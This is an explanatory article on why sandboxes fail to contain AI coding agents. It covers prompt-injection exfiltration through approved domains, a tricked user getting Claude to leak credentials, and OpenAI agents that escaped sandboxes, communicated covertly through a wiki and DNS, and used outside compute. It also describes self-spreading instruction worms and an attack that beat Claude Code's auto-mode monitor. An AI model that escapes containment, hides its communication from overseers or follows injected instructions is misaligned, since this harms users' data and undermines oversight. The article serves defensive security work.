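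The model's own safeguards are a layer of protection that does not depend on the kernel. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during this type of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and control software. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies made these assessments afterwards, when they knew what to look for, and a lower rate of attempts does not make the boundary stronger.

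In two cases from 2025 that Charrier and colleagues describe, attackers on Android combined a flaw in Chrome's renderer with one in a graphics library and another in the kernel or a driver. The layers did not stop the attackers, but did force them to use three flaws. Attackers on Samsung phones that year needed only one, because a picture-reading library ran without a sandbox of its own, inside a service that had access to all of the user's photos and videos.

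## What harm can pass through a sandbox that works?

An attacker who cannot get out of a sandbox can still use whatever its policy allows. A document viewer needs so few permissions that this may not matter much, but a coding agent needs many. Suppose Ana gives her agent these permissions to work on her web shop:

| Permission | What the agent needs it for | Harm it also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Change files in the shop's folder | Repairing the code | Deleting the price list or adding a flaw to the checkout |
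| Contact a site that hosts code | Downloading a library | Uploading Ana's customer list to a stranger's account there |
| Edit the build script | Adding a step for the new library | Leaving commands that run with all of Ana's rights when she next builds the shop |

The sandbox would let each of these harmful actions through, because each one matches a rule that Ana chose.

### Damage inside the workspace

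Claude Cowork's virtual machine keeps the agent's code away from most of the user's disk, but Anthropic acknowledges that a hijacked Claude could still damage the workspace folder. Denying an agent permission to delete files in a shared folder gives limited protection, since a program that can write to a file can usually replace its contents. A copy that the agent cannot change protects better. If Ana's sandbox keeps the agent out of the project's Git history, she can restore a deleted price list in a minute. She can also undo a flaw in the checkout, but only after somebody notices it.

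### Data sent to an approved destination

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers because the model runs there. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a workspace file could make Claude upload other workspace files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as designed, and the proxy that checked outgoing traffic allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain.

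Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, to inspect requests to its own service. It accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so an upload to someone else's account fails. It also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the sender's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But an attacker who took over the virtual machine's kernel might be able to tamper with a proxy running there.

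Before this, Anthropic had treated the list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as granting a capability, because approving a domain adds every function reachable there to the attack surface. Ana's code-hosting site, for instance, probably allows uploads as well as downloads. To allow only downloads, her proxy would have to decrypt the requests and determine what each one does, which Claude Code's proxy does not do.

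ChatGPT had a similar weakness in its previews of web pages. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI allowed scripts from only a few domains, but one was YouTube, which had a function that could return a script of the attacker's choice. The attack also needed a flaw in how ChatGPT's page handled messages. OpenAI fixed the weakness and paid the finders, Parameter Labs, $5,000.

Instructions can also reach the agent through its own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Little marked the request as suspicious, because it came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak, either by keeping the credentials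 out of reach or by blocking the destination. If the destination had been on the approved list, only the limit on reading would have helped, and Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files by default.

A sandboxed program with network access can also harm outsiders. During OpenAI's incident in July, an escaped agent ran code in sandboxes that a customer had rented from a company called Modal. The customer had published an address that let anyone use them. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that nobody had broken the company's isolation. The sandboxes protected Modal's computers, but the agent could still use them as a base.

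### Files that trusted programs act on

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code had run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code loaded a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings could include commands to run automatically, so a developer who only wanted to look at a stranger's project could end up running the stranger's commands.

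Claude Code now reads or acts on a project's settings only after the user accepts the folder. This gives users a choice, but it doesn't help someone who accepts every folder out of habit. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as cautiously as a request from the internet.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July 2026 that agents could affect the host by writing project files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later acted on. The defence is to treat everything the agent has written as untrusted, even after the agent has finished. Host programs should either run inside the same sandbox or wait for the user to review the project's settings and scripts before loading or running them. The sandbox can also make the most dangerous files read-only, as Codex does with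 the `.git` folder, but somebody has to update the list of dangerous files as developers install new tools.

An agent's own notes pose the same problem. Many agents save memories and instructions and load them again at the next start, so a prompt injection that gets into those files can return in every later session. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, avoids this by deleting the files in its code sandbox after each session, but this also means Claude cannot keep a project there from one session to the next.

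### Which of these cases Lampson foresaw

Cowork's requests to Anthropic are like the bill on Lampson's list of leaks, because the product cannot work without them. Lampson wanted the customer to fix the bill in advance. Anthropic's second proxy fixes which account a request belongs to, but it cannot fix the contents in advance, since Claude has to send text from the workspace to the model.

Recent incidents also involved shared storage, another channel on Lampson's list. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of an internal model in September 2026 because an agent had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. DNS finds the network address for a website's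 name, and using it for conversation comes close to what Lampson called a covert channel.

Lampson left damage to the workspace out of his problem because he reasoned that bad work at least leaves evidence. This is true of a deleted price list, but a well-hidden flaw in the checkout may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. His list of leaks also treated files as a way to carry data to a person who wanted it. A build script carries commands, which do harm when the customer's own trusted program runs them. Stopping every leak would therefore still leave Ana's computer exposed.

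Lampson's customer also knew which program to distrust. Ana may have good reason to trust the company that made her agent, but an attacker can still influence the agent through a file it reads.

### Is sandboxing sufficient for agents?

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, addressed this question after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly by assessing other people's arguments. Kapoor and Narayanan describe two camps, one in cybersecurity and one in AI safety, and look for a middle ground.

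The first argument for relying on sandboxes is that some of the ones that failed were poor. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have made the same kind of escape. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Green partly supports this, noting that OpenAI left a kernel flaw unpatched for weeks after its publication. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, had expected trouble from badly configured sandboxes on users' own computers, not at the leading laboratories.

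A sandbox blocks a forbidden action whether the cause is an attacker, a misunderstanding or a goal that the model should not have. Developers can list what the sandbox permits and test it, but they cannot test every text that might influence a model. A reader commenting on the blog thezvi wrote that someone could in theory prove a sandbox secure, but that it is unclear how anyone could prove that a model has the right aims.

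The same comment also contains the main objection, that people build models to use them and even ordinary use requires the internet. A perfect sandbox enforces a policy, but the policy for an agent that answers email has to let it read strangers' messages and send replies.

Green's example is a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they could leave instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal agents with different owners could pass on instructions in the same way through email, Slack or shared documents. Green describes "the two halves of a worm" as text that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the text to others. Such a worm could spread even while each agent's sandbox enforced all its rules. OpenAI has shown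 that self-copying instructions of this kind can work, although Green had not seen any in the wild by the end of September.

In a simple model of such a worm, each hijacked agent sends the text to *n* new agents and a fraction *p* of them obey, so it hijacks *n* × *p* more on average. The worm can keep growing only if *n* × *p* is greater than 1. With *p* = 0.1%, each hijacked agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others. With *p* = 5%, just over 20 would be enough. Training the model reduces *p* and limiting whom an agent may contact reduces *n*, so the effects of the two defences multiply.

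People in AI safety mostly see the incidents as a failure of alignment, meaning the models did not have the aims their developers intended. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, this group expects the problem to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. A model pursuing the wrong aim could look for harmful uses of its permissions without an attacker prompting it.

Both sides have a good case, but for different kinds of work. A sandbox can be almost enough for Ana's picture converter, because she knows which files it needs and can block everything else. An agent that reads strangers' text, holds private data and can send messages needs other protection too, because the harmful actions use the same permissions as the useful ones.

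*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for general-purpose assistants. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents that can manage a user's files, email and calendar. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and all four agents fed trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. They found that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws, but that some capabilities remain "insecure by design". They left out coding agents, which they considered more tightly controlled.

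### Narrower permissions

A sandbox usually controls which services an agent can reach but not what the agent does there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses an agent that handled gym reservations. The agent's permissions limited which function it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular person, action and resource, and ensuring that an agent can pass only part of its authority to another.

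For Ana, this could mean letting the agent read the shop's test database but not change it. The agent could then diagnose a wrong price, but it could not test a repair that must write to the database. *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution* (O'Shei, 2026) warns that tests fail when the agent cannot reach the databases and internal services they need, which tempts developers to loosen the network rules until little isolation remains. Pirch and colleagues likewise found that agents designed mainly for security typically have fewer features. Narrow permissions therefore work best for repeated tasks, where working out the right list is worth the effort.

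### Credentials kept outside

A program cannot leak a password or key that it never receives. Willison describes how Deno Sandbox, a hosted service, gives the program a placeholder instead of the real key. When the program sends a request to an approved host, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the key. Existing code can keep working, and a hijacked program that steals the placeholder cannot use it elsewhere.

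A sandboxed program that holds only a placeholder for a key can still misuse the key while it runs, because the proxy adds the real key to harmful requests as well as useful ones. If the key allows customer records to be deleted, the program can delete them using the placeholder. Docker's *17,600 Actions* therefore recommends limiting each credential to the operation that needs it.

The user loses little once this method is set up, although somebody has to configure each service. The proxy becomes sensitive because it holds the keys and changes the requests. Anthropic's experience with its own proxy is a reason to keep the proxy's code small and test it carefully.

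### Review before changes take effect

If Ana reviews the agent's changes in a copy of the project before accepting them, she can catch damage to the workspace and scripts that would later run on the host. The review can't bring back data the agent has already sent, so she still needs to limit the agent's network access.

Reviewing an agent's changes takes the user's attention. If the agent runs 50 commands and changes six files, one review of those files interrupts her far less than 50 requests for approval. But she can miss a small flaw in a long set of changes, and she may start accepting changes without reading them. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, argues that approving every action defeats much of the point of using an agent. It would let routine, reversible actions proceed with very little delay and require explicit approval for destructive actions and those that affect other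 systems.

### Monitoring

Monitoring can catch harm that nobody anticipated when writing the policy, but it is hard to tell when a permitted action is harmful. Anthropic notes that after a prompt injection leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Its products can therefore inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, which adds some delay and does not catch everything. Docker recommends also examining sequences and bursts of actions, because an agent may drift from its task over thousands of steps that each look plausible.

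Automatic monitors also make mistakes. Claude Code's auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions. If its errors were independent, the probability that it would let through at least one of ten such actions would be 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that reportedly worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command. Rehberger recommends monitoring unattended agents and running them in a sandbox with limited network access and no access to home folders or credentials.

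Someone also has to act on what a monitor finds. According to Green, a team at OpenAI saw an agent posting messages to other agents in late May but took no action. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security industry is looking for ways to control agents without making them less useful. It quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wants systems "whose behavior we can observe, limits we can test". For Ana, an alert is most useful if it stops the agent before it sends anything, because she can restore a damaged file from a copy but can't get a customer list back once a stranger has it.
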